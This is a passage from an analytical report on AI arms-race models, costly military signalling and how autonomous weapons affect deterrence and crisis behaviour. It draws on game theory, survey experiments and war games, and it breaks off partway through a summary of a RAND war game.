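David Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is less hopeful. In his model, both sides are already racing and each assumes the other is accelerating. A catastrophe would hurt both sides whoever caused it, so its size does not affect when they deploy, and agreeing that AGI is very dangerous would not stop them. Tan expects verification to slow development but destabilize the final stage, when one side may be about to break out. Judging by the earlier models, one possible reason is that inspectors might reveal that the rivals are almost level.

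Timing matters more in Fudenberg and Koh's model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), where two companies can change their speed at any time. The risk of disaster depends on how far the more advanced company has moved beyond what safety research can handle. Each company may hold back because it knows the other would react if it didn't. Fudenberg and Koh classify the model by Armstrong and colleagues, and a 2026 one by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, as games in which each side decides once and for all, so neither can respond if its rival speeds up.

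Secrecy weakens this restraint. Suppose safety research advances at 40% of the companies' top speed, and both companies have slowed down to match it. If one secretly returns to top speed and the other takes six months to find out, the first gains a lead worth 0.3 years of work at top speed. If finding out takes a year, the lead is 0.6 years. Fudenberg and Koh therefore favour openness about the systems that companies have built but not yet released. They think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

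This is consistent with the finding that disclosure can be dangerous. Learning that a rival is close may tempt a state to rush, but both sides can hold back more easily if each can see whether the other is speeding up. An agreement could try to make a rival's acceleration visible without revealing how close the rival is. For example, inspectors could check that a company has done its safety tests without telling its rivals the scores. That would be hard to arrange, because test records usually reveal something about the system.

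### Do real states behave like these racers?

Armstrong and colleagues, like Emery-Xu and colleagues, represent a state's or team's capability with a single number, but real rivals can be ahead in different areas. Abraham and colleagues mention evidence that the United States may be concentrating on the most advanced models and China on putting AI to wide use. Even if both governments published everything, each could still believe it was ahead, or each could believe it was behind. Competition in most military AI also has no finish line. If a rival fields a better drone first, a state can usually copy it or find a way to shoot it down.

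States may also disagree about how decisive a lead in AI would be. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that both sides know this, but they point out that a state might cut corners on safety just because it thinks its rival believes the race is decisive. Convincing a government that a small lead would be decisive could therefore make the race more dangerous, even if neither side's capabilities change.

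In a preprint of their article, Emery-Xu and colleagues added that they assume each extra unit of safety reduces performance by the same amount. In practice, the first few tests of a weapon may find most of its serious faults. If so, even close rivals would have good reason to run those tests, and the model overestimates how much safety they would give up.

The models also treat each state as one person who calculates correctly. In a real weapons programme, a manager may cut the number of tests to meet a deadline, as the V-22's developers did. That manager may never have seen an intelligence estimate of a rival's AI.

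*Humans Are More Diverse* and *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (both 2026) used experimental games in which two companies choose safe or unsafe development over several rounds. In the second study, paired participants saw the same information on their screens, and those who fell behind became more likely to choose unsafe development. This gives some support to the idea that a state is dangerous when it is behind but still thinks it can win. It gives less support to the claim that disclosure calms the weaker side, unless that side is too far behind to have any hope.

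In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a player advances 1.5 steps in an unsafe round and 1 step in a safe one. Unsafe development also has a higher payoff in each round, whatever the rival does, but it adds to a risk of failure that only the winner faces. Advanced language models followed more extreme strategies in this game than people did, so they would be poor stand-ins for human decision-makers. The game also leaves out the shared disaster that is central to the other race models, and neither experiment can show how a government would act with a war at stake.

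The models of public knowledge assume that what each side learns is true. Real governments choose what to reveal, and they often have good reasons to hide or exaggerate their capabilities. Khrushchev hoped his boasts would make the United States give up the missile race, but they had the opposite effect. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race by credibly sharing its capabilities, but doing so would have required Khrushchev to admit that he was bluffing.

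## Does investing in military AI show resolve?

Investing in military AI shows resolve only if a state that meant to back down would not have made the same investment. Much AI spending fails this test, because it brings savings or useful software even if the state never stands firm in a dispute. Spending is still more credible than boasts like Khrushchev's, since a rival can see some of what the money buys.

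### Arms programmes as messages

In "The Dialogue of Competitive Armament", the last chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling described weapons programmes as a conversation that rivals hold all the time, mostly without admitting it (excerpted in Isegoria's *Don’t speak directly at him, but speak seriously to some serious audience*, 2026). An American defense secretary who announced how many missiles the country planned to have in each coming year also gave Soviet planners a figure to work from.

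During the Berlin dispute in the summer of 1961, Kennedy raised the American defence budget and Khrushchev quickly announced his own increases. Khrushchev could not or would not say how he would spend the money, and many of the American increases had little to do with Berlin. Schelling thought the two leaders were using their budgets to threaten and answer each other, in what looked "very much like negotiation in pantomime".

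A state can also try to talk a rival out of arming. In 1912 Winston Churchill, who ran the British navy, learned that Germany planned to buy a quarter more battleships than he had expected. The British cabinet sent a minister to Berlin to say that Britain would keep to its original plan if Germany did, but would build two ships for every extra German one. Germany expanded its navy anyway. Schelling thought Britain had lost nothing by trying. France had given up a similar race in the 1860s after Britain showed it would keep a lead of three to two. But these messages were about willingness to keep building, and a state may be willing to outbuild a rival without being willing to fight it.

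Schelling doubted that governments were good at communicating with rivals about weapons. Much of what an American government says about weapons answers questions from Congress or the press. A rival may copy a programme because it assumes the other side has good reasons for it, or one of the rival's armed services may use the programme to win a budget dispute. Pentagon officials who promote an AI project to Congress may not be thinking about Beijing, but Chinese analysts will read what they say.

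### What a purchase can tell a rival

Suppose the defender of the island in the earlier examples builds a large drone factory. The factory may add capability by giving the defender more drones. It may commit the defender to keep competing, because further drones will be cheap to make once the factory exists. It may also reveal resolve, if only a state that cared a great deal about the island would have paid for it.

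If the challenger then holds back, the defender can't tell whether the challenger has raised its estimate of the drones or of the defender's resolve. The difference would matter if the challenger later found a way to jam the drones. A challenger impressed only by the drones might then attack, but one impressed by the defender's resolve would still expect a fight.

### Capacity that a state cannot sell back

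The economist Avinash Dixit explained in a 1980 article how investment can commit a company to compete. In his model, an established company chooses how much production capacity to build before a possible competitor decides whether to enter the market.

Suppose capacity costs 30 per unit, making a unit costs another 30, and the market price is 120 minus the two companies' total output. If the established company has built no capacity in advance, each unit costs either company 60. Each company then makes 20 units, the units sell at 80, and the newcomer earns 400 before the cost of entry. If entering the market costs 200, the newcomer enters.

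Now suppose the established company builds capacity for 40 units first. It has already spent that money, so making another unit costs it only 30, and its best response to competition is to make all 40. The newcomer can earn at most 100, by making 10 units and selling them at 70. That doesn't cover the entry cost of 200, so the newcomer stays out.

This works only because the established company can't get its money back. If it could resell unused capacity for 30 a unit, using that capacity would mean giving up the 30, which would bring the cost of each unit back to 60. The newcomer could then expect it to cut production and share the market. Capacity also wouldn't deter the newcomer if the company would leave it idle after the newcomer arrived.

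By this standard, some military AI spending commits a state much more than the rest. An army can rent a data centre to civilian users or use it to process payrolls, so owning one does little to commit it to an autonomous weapons programme. A factory designed for one type of attack drone has few other buyers, and crews who have spent years learning to use the drones are also hard to reassign. But even the factory mainly commits the state to making drones. It makes fighting more likely only to the extent that having many cheap drones makes a war less costly or easier to win.

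### When does a cost reveal resolve?

Dixit's newcomer knows the established company's costs and can work out what the company will do. A rival in a crisis usually doesn't know how much the other state is willing to bear. A costly signal gives the rival information because a state willing to bear less would not find the action worth taking. The political scientist James Fearon described two such signals in 1997. A state can sink costs by using resources now that it can't recover, whatever happens later. It can also tie its hands by making it more damaging to back down later, for example by staking its leader's reputation on a public threat.

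One way a state can show resolve is by sinking costs, which means spending money it can't recover. Suppose deterring an attack is worth 10 to a resolved state and 4 to an unresolved one, and a rival will hold back if it believes the state is resolved. Only a resolved state would gain by spending 5 to deter the attack, so a rival that sees the spending can conclude that the state is resolved.

Now suppose the outlay also returns 3 in other benefits, so its net cost is 2. If the rival still took it as proof of resolve, the resolved state would come out 8 ahead and the unresolved state 2 ahead. Both would pay, so the rival would learn nothing from the payment. To separate the two again, the outlay would have to exceed 7, making the net cost more than 4.

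Much spending on AI brings returns of this kind. A ministry that buys computing power can use it to schedule repairs and translate documents. A government that subsidises an AI company may get tax revenue and a stronger economy. If these returns exceed the cost, any government that can afford the investment has a reason to make it, however little it cares about the disputed territory. A large AI budget may still frighten a rival, but it would do so by raising the rival's estimate of the government's capability rather than of its resolve.

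Wealth causes a similar problem. A rich state may miss the 5 so little that even an unresolved government would spend it. The rival would have to judge what the state gave up, which the headline figure doesn't show. An AI programme funded by scrapping ships the navy badly wanted would be better evidence of resolve than one funded from a growing budget, unless the government thought the ships were obsolete.

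### Four ways to pay for a signal

In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), Quek argued that Fearon's list was incomplete. A state can incur the cost of a signal now or later, and the final cost may or may not depend on whether it carries out its threat, which gives four combinations. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a CSET study, applied them to AI.

| Mechanism | When the state pays | Does the cost depend on what it does next? | Military example | CSET's example for AI |
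|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Building a base abroad | Building large testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Running the base every year | Continuing to verify AI systems |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, it pays if it backs down | Making a public threat | Publicly promising to test AI models |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, it can offset some of the cost by following through | Buying weapons that a war would require | Investing in AI whose workings people can interpret |

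Installment costs can be large. Quek estimated that running one NATO nuclear base costs about $260 million a year, whereas building the special facilities for nuclear weapons at existing airbases cost $384 million in total. Military AI also needs continual spending, because engineers have to retrain models as enemies change their tactics. But a later government might cancel the payments, so a rival has reason to discount them.

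Reducible costs are especially relevant to drones. Suppose a state spends 5 on drones, 3 of which it would have had to spend in a war anyway. If it fights, it saves the 3, but if it backs down, it loses the whole 5. An unresolved state that never intends to fight can't count on the saving, so it still won't pay 5 to imitate a resolved one. In the earlier example, the return of 3 from civilian uses spoiled the signal because both kinds of state received it.

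A state can also reduce the losses it would suffer in a war without improving its chance of winning. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy moved the families of American personnel out of the base at Guantanamo. Soviet intelligence also reported an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties, and Khrushchev saw the report shortly before he wrote his letter of 26 October proposing a settlement. Quek suggested that signals like these help explain how gestures that demand little of the sender can be convincing. But the Soviet leadership had already decided to avoid war, so the hospital report may have affected when Khrushchev proposed a settlement more than whether he did.

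### Choosing the rule before the crisis

A state might not have to spend much on signals if it could commit to a signalling rule before it knew how resolved it would be. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) models a defender that announces such a rule, learns how much it values the thing in dispute, and then sends whatever signal the rule requires. The challenger sees the rule and the signal and decides whether to attack. If attacked, the defender can still fight or give way.

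Suppose again that passing for resolved is worth 4 to an unresolved state. Without a rule, a resolved state has to spend about 4 to stop the unresolved one from copying it. A binding rule prevents this copying, so the two states only need to do visibly different things. One can do nothing while the other takes the cheapest action a rival would notice, which might cost 0.1.

It is cheapest to give the costly action to whichever type is less likely to occur. The table shows the average cost of signalling.

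| Chance of being resolved | No rule | Rule: resolved state pays 0.1 | Rule: unresolved state pays 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.2 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| 80% | 3.2 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

If the state is probably resolved, it does best with the rule in the last column. Under this rule, spending money shows weakness and doing nothing shows resolve, which Sawada and colleagues call "reversal of meaning". A rival that did not know the rule would draw the opposite conclusion.

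The rule can also lead to fewer wars than tying hands. Suppose a third of possible challengers would attack even if they were certain the defender would fight, and the defender is equally likely to be resolved or unresolved. If signals reveal which type the defender is, war breaks out one time in six, because an unresolved defender gives way. If the defender ties its hands so tightly that it would fight even when unresolved, war breaks out one time in three. Tying hands too loosely also leads to more wars than the rule does, because unresolved defenders bluff and challengers sometimes test a defender that is in fact resolved.

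The defender itself still does better with tied hands if it can make the penalty for backing down large enough, because it then deters every challenger that can be deterred and never incurs the penalty. Sawada and colleagues doubt that states can often do this, citing historical studies that found little sign of such large penalties. When the defender can create only a small penalty, the rule is better for it as well as safer. These comparisons assume that the defender benefits on average when challengers can tell the two types apart. In the model, this is generally true when challengers value the prize highly relative to the cost of war.

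Real governments would find it hard to bind themselves in this way. Sawada and colleagues suggest using laws, and point to the American DEFCON system, which matches levels of threat with prepared military steps. During the Cuban missile crisis, McNamara warned that the Soviets would notice at once if American forces lowered their alert, and that the alert was wearing out large amounts of spare parts. But DEFCON responds mainly to outside danger. Under a law about resolve, officials would have to measure how much their own government was willing to lose, and a government with little resolve would have to reveal its weakness when it most wanted to hide it. Sawada and colleagues also suggest that an algorithm could carry out the rule, which would make cheating harder but would not solve the problem of measuring resolve. Their model assumes that the state can't break the rule, and they leave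 weaker forms of commitment to later research.

No government has announced in advance that its military AI budget will depend on how much it cares about a dispute, for example that it will buy more drones if it cares about an island and fewer if it doesn't. A rival therefore has to judge its resolve by what the purchase really cost.

### Replicator and the Autonomous Warfare Command

In August 2023, Kathleen Hicks, then the US deputy defense secretary, announced the Replicator drone programme to offset China's greater numbers of ships, missiles and people. She set a target of fielding several thousand systems within 18 to 24 months. In speeches at the time, Hicks said she wanted Chinese leaders to consider the risks of aggression every morning and decide that "today is not the day". According to press reports, the Pentagon had received only hundreds of systems by the August 2025 deadline.

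Those hundreds of systems added some capability, though the Pentagon kept part of the list secret. Replicator was weak as a commitment. Hicks said it would not create a new bureaucracy, and the lack of one made it quicker to start but left few people with a stake in continuing it. It cost roughly $500 million a year, less than a thousandth of the defence budget, which even a government with no intention of defending Taiwan could easily have afforded.

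The public deadline might have tied the government's hands, because missing it would be embarrassing. But the officials who set it left office seven months before it passed, and their successors could blame them. The deadline was also for deliveries, so missing it suggested that American industry was slow but gave little indication of whether the United States would fight.

The Autonomous Warfare Command could bind future governments more. Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026 as a command with "service-like authorities" to speed up the use of autonomous systems across the armed forces (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A temporary team called Project Agincourt is preparing for the command by connecting soldiers who use the equipment with the entrepreneurs who build it. The Pentagon still needs legislation from Congress and hopes to establish the command on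 1 October 2027.

The announcement added no drones, but each military department is starting to create career paths for specialists in autonomous warfare. Once thousands of people have built careers on autonomous systems, they will argue for new systems, as air forces have argued for bombers. A law would also be harder to undo than a speech. Chinese planners could reasonably conclude that the United States will still be competing in this field in the 2030s.

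They would have much less reason to conclude that the United States is more willing to fight over Taiwan. Vincent reports that Hegseth justified the command with lessons he drew from Ukraine about adapting quickly. A government that had privately decided to stay out of a war over Taiwan could draw the same lessons, since it would still want modern forces for other wars. The command could become better evidence of resolve if the United States kept paying for it after these reasons had faded, or gave up something valuable to do so.

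### Signals meant to reassure

Most of the AI signals that CSET proposes are meant to calm a rival. Promising to test AI models, or setting up a system to check how data centres use their chips, would show that a state is careful or keeps its agreements, but not that it is ready to fight. *Decoding Intentions* examines military AI and autonomy, governments' promotion of "democratic AI" that respects rights and privacy, and companies' release of language models.

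Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, explains why reassurance is harder than showing resolve. A state that wants concessions tries to look more opposed to its rival than it is, while a state that wants to reassure tries to look less opposed. Three differences follow:

- A growing power has reason to cooperate while it is weak, whatever it plans to do later, so a rival can't rely on its present restraint. Its threats become easier to believe as it grows, because it will be more willing to fight.
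- Reassurance often leaves even an honest state less safe. A resolved state can make a threat that costs it nothing as long as it means to follow through.
- A rival may not know why a state is cooperating. A government that accepts limits on autonomous weapons may want peace, or it may care little about that kind of weapon. A state seeking concessions has more reason to be open about which issues matter to it.

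Suppose a peaceful state could let foreign inspectors examine its autonomous weapons. The trust it gained would be worth 2, but the expected loss from exposing weaknesses would be 3, so it would refuse. A hostile state would refuse too, and a rival couldn't tell from a refusal whether the state was peaceful.

Some of CSET's proposals would deal with this problem better than others. A testing centre makes weapons more reliable as well as safer, so even an aggressive state has reason to build one, and doing so reveals little about its intentions. Continuing verification would be more informative, because a state with something to hide should have more to lose from it. CSET's definition of a costly signal is also somewhat loose. It describes a penalty that the sender suffers for backing down or breaking a promise, which fits tied hands but not sunk costs, since a state bears those whatever it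 does.

CSET also warns that American statements about democratic AI may alienate partners who don't share those values and invite charges of hypocrisy, and that companies may send signals that conflict with their government's. It recommends that officials practise interpreting signals in war games and discuss them with both allies and competitors, which would at least show them where a rival reads an action differently.

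Some investments can make a rival safer without reassuring it about the investor's aims. Schelling observed that neither side loses when the other gets better at avoiding false alarms or unauthorised launches. An AI system that reliably distinguished a missile attack from a sensor fault would be an example. A hostile state would want such a system as much as a peaceful one would, so buying it would not prove good intentions, but it would make an accidental war less likely.

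People may also believe hostile signals more readily than friendly ones. *Quick on the Draw*, a survey experiment on a representative sample of the American public, found that people saw the mobilisation of a small part of an army as credible evidence of hostility, but did not see even a large withdrawal as conciliatory. If officials react the same way, a rival might see a modest drone programme as a threat but dismiss a large cut to it.

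### Do receivers read costs as senders expect?

Signalling only works if the rival draws the conclusion the sender intended. Quek (2016), in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, tested this with games played for money, online and in a laboratory at MIT. Players he randomly assigned greater resolve were more likely to sink costs, as the theory predicts. But their opponents were just as likely to give way without the costly signal as with it. Threats that cost nothing worked 51% of the time online and 56% in the laboratory.

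The signal in those games cost only 2 on a scale from 0 to 10, so Quek later tested a higher cost as well. In December 2017 he asked 1,707 American adults about a country that threatens war unless another country leaves disputed territory. Participants rated how likely the country was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

| Kind of cost | No cost | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
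|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For sunk costs and tied hands, a large cost made the threat more believable than no cost did, but a small cost did not. Fearon had suggested that a half-hearted signal might show that the sender lacked the resolve for a larger one. Installment costs had the weakest effect, and even the difference between paying 10 and paying nothing could have been due to chance. Only reducible costs made the threat more believable whether they were small or large. For military AI, these results would favour buying equipment that a war would use up over announcing a small pilot project or a long spending plan.

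The wording of the questions also affected the answers. All four threats in the "no cost" column cost the sender nothing, yet their scores ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. People may have reacted partly to hearing that the country would "pay a cost" or "get back a value", so the table is better evidence of the effect of raising each kind of cost than of which kind is most believable overall. Participants also knew the exact cost, which a real rival rarely does.

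Politicians may read signals somewhat better than the players in Quek's first games did. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, ran a survey experiment on members of the Israeli parliament and found that both sinking costs and tying hands affected their judgements of resolve. Members varied in how credible they found the signals, and their general views on foreign policy explained this variation better than their military or political experience did. The same drone programme might therefore convince one minister in a rival's cabinet but not another.

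## What do autonomous weapons signal in a crisis?

When a state sends autonomous weapons into a crisis, it shows that it can fight without losing many of its own people. This makes its threats against a weak rival easier to believe, but gives a strong rival little reason to think the state would accept a war with heavy losses. A rival may also be unable to tell whether anyone ordered what the weapons did.

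### What a tripwire loses without troops

During the Cold War, the United States kept thousands of troops in Germany as a tripwire. The Stanford political scientist Amy Zegart (2014) wrote in *Deterrence in the Drone Age* that they were there "to die" rather than to win a ground war against the Soviet Union. Their deaths would have made it very hard for an American president to stay out of the war.

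Suppose a protecting state would lose 3 units by fighting to recover an ally's island and 1 by abandoning the ally. It will abandon the ally, and an invader can work this out beforehand. But if the invasion killed several hundred of the state's soldiers, public anger might add 5 to the loss from abandoning the ally, bringing it to 6, so the state would fight. If the invasion destroyed several hundred machines instead, and the anger added only 1, the loss would be 2 and the state would still abandon its ally.

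*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (Leys, 2018) describes a hypothetical case in Korea. A congressional report urges the Pentagon to replace American soldiers in the Demilitarized Zone with robotic sentries, which it says would be at least as effective. South Korea wants the sentries but also wants the soldiers to stay. If the soldiers left anyway, Leys thinks, South Korea might doubt the American promise to defend it and build up its own forces, possibly including nuclear weapons. Adding robots without withdrawing the soldiers could have the opposite effect, because the garrison would fight better and American lives would still be at risk.

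### Threatening a weak state and threatening an equal

Sterbenz and Trager (2019), in *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats*, argued that the effect of these weapons depends on how much damage the target can do in return. In their account, a challenger is resolved to fight if

*pv* > *c*,

where *p* is its chance of winning, *v* is how much it values the prize, and *c* is what the war would cost it. A state that would only bluff therefore values the prize at no more than *c*/*p*. If the target gives in to any challenger that makes a sufficiently costly preparation for war, a preparation costing just over *c*/*p* is enough to put off every bluffer.

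The table applies this to a weak target, which can't reach the challenger's territory, and to an equally strong one, which would do 20 units of damage there. Using autonomous weapons reduces the challenger's losses by 3 units in either war. For simplicity, the table assumes that the weapons don't change the challenger's chance of winning.

| Target | Challenger's forces | Chance of winning | Cost of war | Cost of a signal that rules out bluffing |
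|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Crewed | 80% | 4 | 5 |
| Weak | Autonomous | 80% | 1 | 1.25 |
| Equal | Crewed | 50% | 24 | 48 |
| Equal | Autonomous | 50% | 21 | 42 |

The cost of a convincing signal falls by three quarters against the weak target, but by only an eighth against the equal opponent. Moving some autonomous weapons to the border may be enough to convince the weak target. Sterbenz and Trager therefore expect states facing strong rivals to keep using tripwire forces and other costly signals. They also think a willingness to risk soldiers' lives will become more persuasive as machines make such risks less necessary.

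Cheap weapons can weaken a signal even against a weak state, because deploying them also costs little. If moving them to the border costs only 0.5, a state that values the prize at 1 might do so as a bluff. Sterbenz and Trager expect mobilisation to become less useful as a sunk-cost signal in a particular crisis.

Private diplomacy may not make up for the missing signal of resolve. A demand is often convincing because making it carries risks, such as the target striking first or forming an alliance. A very strong state has little to fear from either, so its demands reveal less about its resolve. Sterbenz and Trager expect such a state to rely more on its reputation for carrying out threats. That could lead to more wars, since both sides may refuse to compromise for fear of looking weak.

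Strong states may also make more threats over minor issues. In the table's example, a challenger that values the prize at 3 would not fight the weak target with crewed forces, because its expected gain of 2.4 is less than the cost of 4. Autonomous weapons reduce the cost to 1, so the challenger would fight.

Some military players have treated crewed and uncrewed aircraft as different signals. In a game described in Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (2019), players could send either a B-2 bomber or a similar uncrewed aircraft. Some chose the B-2 because it showed "skin in the game", but many teams asked to send both. Erik Lin-Greenberg, the political scientist who ran the game, said the crewed bomber signalled resolve and the uncrewed aircraft signalled capability.

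### Can cheap force be more convincing?

Zegart argued that a costly deployment may show a willingness to start a war but not to continue it. In a long war, a rival can hope that voters will tire of the deaths and the expense. Zegart pointed out that a Reaper drone cost about $12 million, a tenth as much as a crewed F-22 fighter, and put no pilot at risk. A state using drones could therefore keep up its attacks for longer.

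Suppose a target can hold out for a year under bombardment, and making it give in is worth 10 to the attacker. A campaign with crewed aircraft imposes a burden on the attacker of 2 a month, counting money, losses and public support. That comes to 24 over the year, well above 10, so the target can expect the attacker to stop early. If drones reduce the burden to 0.5 a month, the total falls to 6, and the threat to continue becomes believable.

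Zegart later surveyed 259 foreign military officers studying at American military colleges between 2015 and 2017. According to the abstract of her article *Cheap fights, credible threats*, costly signals were less credible than theorists had assumed. But the officers were answering a survey, not deciding whether to give in to a real threat. Stanford's summary of the research says Zegart limited her argument to cases where a state with armed drones confronts a state without them. She had in mind future drones resembling uncrewed fighter jets, which could survive in defended airspace, not the Reapers of the time.

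Sterbenz and Trager agree with Zegart that lowering the costs of war can make threats more credible. They add that states will still use costly signals, though less costly ones than before.

The political scientist Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain reached nearly the opposite conclusion in her 2016 book *Cheap Threats*, arguing that American threats had become uninformative because the United States could use force with so little sacrifice, by relying on drones, contractors and allies. By her count, six of 11 American attempts at compellence succeeded during the Cold War, but only two of eight did afterwards.

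In *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, Sechser doubted three of the Cold War successes. One was a nuclear threat to China in 1953 that may never have reached Beijing. Without those three, the Cold War success rate falls to 27%, almost the same as the later rate. Sechser also asked why a rival would doubt America's staying power if fighting really required so little sacrifice. He thought the problem was that the wars needed to impose America's will still required too much. In 2011 President Obama ruled out sending ground troops to Libya, so Muammar Gaddafi knew he would not face them. A state that goes to great lengths to protect its soldiers may show a rival how much it fears losing them.

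Cheap force can also make it harder to reassure a target. Grieco and Hutto studied drones in counterterrorism and concluded that armed drones are "poor instruments of coercion" there (quoted in the Atlantic Council's *Grieco in International Politics*, 2021). They found that drones can do serious harm to terrorists but are worse at communicating clear threats and promises of restraint. If a state can keep drones overhead indefinitely at little cost, the people below have less reason to believe that the strikes will stop when they comply.

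Zegart's argument is most plausible when the target can't shoot down the drones or hit back elsewhere, when bombing alone could enforce the demand, and when the target believes that giving in will end the attacks. Willingness to risk lives matters more if the target can do serious damage or if winning would require an occupation. China could strike American bases and ships in a war over Taiwan, so sending a fleet of drones there would not show that the United States was willing to bear the losses from such strikes.

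### When nobody knows who decided

If an autonomous boat fires a warning shot toward another ship, its commander may have ordered the shot, its software may have responded to a movement it was programmed to treat as a threat, or a sensor may have failed. The other ship's crew cannot tell from the shot which of these happened.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival is planning an attack. Then one of the rival's vessels heads straight for one of the government's ships. The rival would order this 60% of the time if it were planning an attack and 10% of the time if it were not. If the vessel has a crew that follows orders, the government should raise its estimate to 72%. But if the vessel is autonomous, and there is also a 30% chance that it would do this without an order, the estimate should rise only to about 45%.

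If a government cannot tell whether a rival's autonomous boats acted on orders, it may discount a warning that the rival meant to give. It may also overreact if it forgets that machines malfunction and mistakes an accident for a deliberate act. The government would have to guess how often the boats act without orders, and the rival may not know either.

Leys described several crises in which such doubts matter. In one scenario, an American fighter flies through disputed airspace with four autonomous escorts, and a Chinese drone comes very close. One escort classifies the drone as a danger to the fighter and rams it. The escort has worked as designed, but each government accuses the other of recklessness. Leys thought the two governments would be less likely to escalate than if a pilot had died, though both might then send more uncrewed patrols. He noted that Americans reacted much more strongly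 when Iran detained ten US Navy personnel in January 2016 than when China seized a Navy underwater drone that December.

In another of Leys's scenarios, a Russian air defence system shoots down a Turkish military jet carrying prominent politicians. Russia says the automatic targeting may have malfunctioned, and nobody can check. The United States, which is Turkey's ally but doesn't want to fight Russia, can accept the explanation and call for an inspection. As Leys put it, "If there is no one to blame, there is no one to bomb." He added that leaders might hold Russia responsible anyway and retaliate to protect their credibility.

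In his last scenario, the same uncertainty has the opposite effect because, unlike in the Turkish case, neither government is looking for a way out. An American autonomous aircraft identifies a Chinese radar as hostile and fires first. Both machines and their records are destroyed, each government blames the other, and a war begins.

Any records that survived could help investigators. The Pentagon's Defense Science Board suggested in 2016 that autonomous systems keep a log that could be used to explain their actions. Leys pointed out that such a log is of limited use once a malfunction has started a conflict. A rival might also suspect that the log's owner had altered it.

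Autonomous weapons could also make a ceasefire harder to keep. Later in Leys's last scenario, the United States sends autonomous submersibles to sink Chinese warships, and the fighting destroys the satellites needed to recall them. After a ceasefire, one submersible sinks a cruiser. China breaks off the talks because the United States has to admit that it can't stop the others. A state that has lost contact with its weapons can't give the assurance that Schelling thought every threat needed.

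Leys acknowledged that these scenarios are invented, though he based them on real incidents and on weapons that already existed or resembled prototypes. They show how misreadings could happen but not how often.

### What happens when a state loses a drone?

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022) uses this contrast to introduce its study of whether states are more restrained when an aircraft has no crew.

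Lin-Greenberg recruited 28 people with military experience and randomly assigned them to seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to plan the American response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over an allied state. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a remotely piloted Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a crewed plane and that its four crew members were dead. The scenarios were otherwise identical.

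| Response | Teams that lost a drone | Teams that lost a crewed plane |
|---|---|---|
| Military strikes | 0 of 4 | 3 of 3 |
| Diplomacy, threats or moving forces instead of strikes | 4 of 4 | 0 of 3 |

One team agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator." Teams that lost a drone still worried that doing nothing would invite more attacks and proposed steps such as fighter escorts and a show of force. One of these teams also recommended a military operation to recover or destroy the wreckage, but only if it was easy. Two of the teams that lost a crewed plane planned to send troops into Katunia to recover the bodies, despite the risk of escalation.

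The sample was small, but the result would be unusual if whether the aircraft had a crew made no difference. If three of the seven teams would have chosen strikes whatever they had lost, random assignment would have put all three in the crewed games only one time in 35.

In the games, losing the crewed plane also meant four deaths, so the effects of the two can't be separated. Lin-Greenberg therefore surveyed 158 American military officers, using a similar story in which the pilot was killed, captured or rescued. The officers chose among five responses, from no action to a limited airstrike. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued.

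Neither study included elected leaders or foreign officers, but real leaders have shown similar restraint. In June 2019 Iran shot down a US Navy drone worth $130 million. President Trump said it would have made "a big, big difference" if someone had been aboard, and the United States responded with a cyberattack. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) concludes that the absence of a crew kept the incident from starting a wider war. But deaths don't always lead to strikes. When North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969, killing 31 people, the United States mobilised large forces but did not attack.

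Restraint after losing a drone may encourage more attacks on drones. Lin-Greenberg reports that another of his war games showed leaders may be more willing to shoot down a drone if they expect little retaliation. Boston University's *The Remote Revolution* reports that he also thinks governments are more willing to start confrontations when their own people are safe, which would make conflicts more frequent but generally less intense. If losing a drone is a fifth as likely to lead to strikes as losing a crewed plane, drones reduce the total number of strikes only if rivals shoot them down less than five times as often as crewed planes.

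These results also suggest that drones would make a poor tripwire, because a rival that destroyed them could expect a mild response. An invasion would be more serious, since the defender would lose territory as well as machines.

Both of Lin-Greenberg's studies concern remotely piloted drones. The restraint he found should largely carry over to the loss of an autonomous weapon, because it has nobody aboard either. But the drones in his studies were unarmed and came under attack, so the studies provide little evidence about how a state would react if an autonomous weapon fired first and its owner blamed a malfunction. Zegart's evidence also concerns drones under human control, but her point about sustaining an attack might apply even more to autonomous weapons, which need fewer operators.

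### RAND's game with autonomous systems

RAND ran a war game that did include autonomous systems and reported the results in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). China was the dominant power in East Asia, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance it. All of them had AI and autonomous systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese organisation, described the main moves:

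- The United States and Japan held exercises near the disputed Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy. China only watched.
- On the advice of its AI, China used a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American side saw no point in this, and the blockade failed.
- China began submarine attacks on shipping and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. It then shot down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting its submarines.
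- The United States and Japan sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths.
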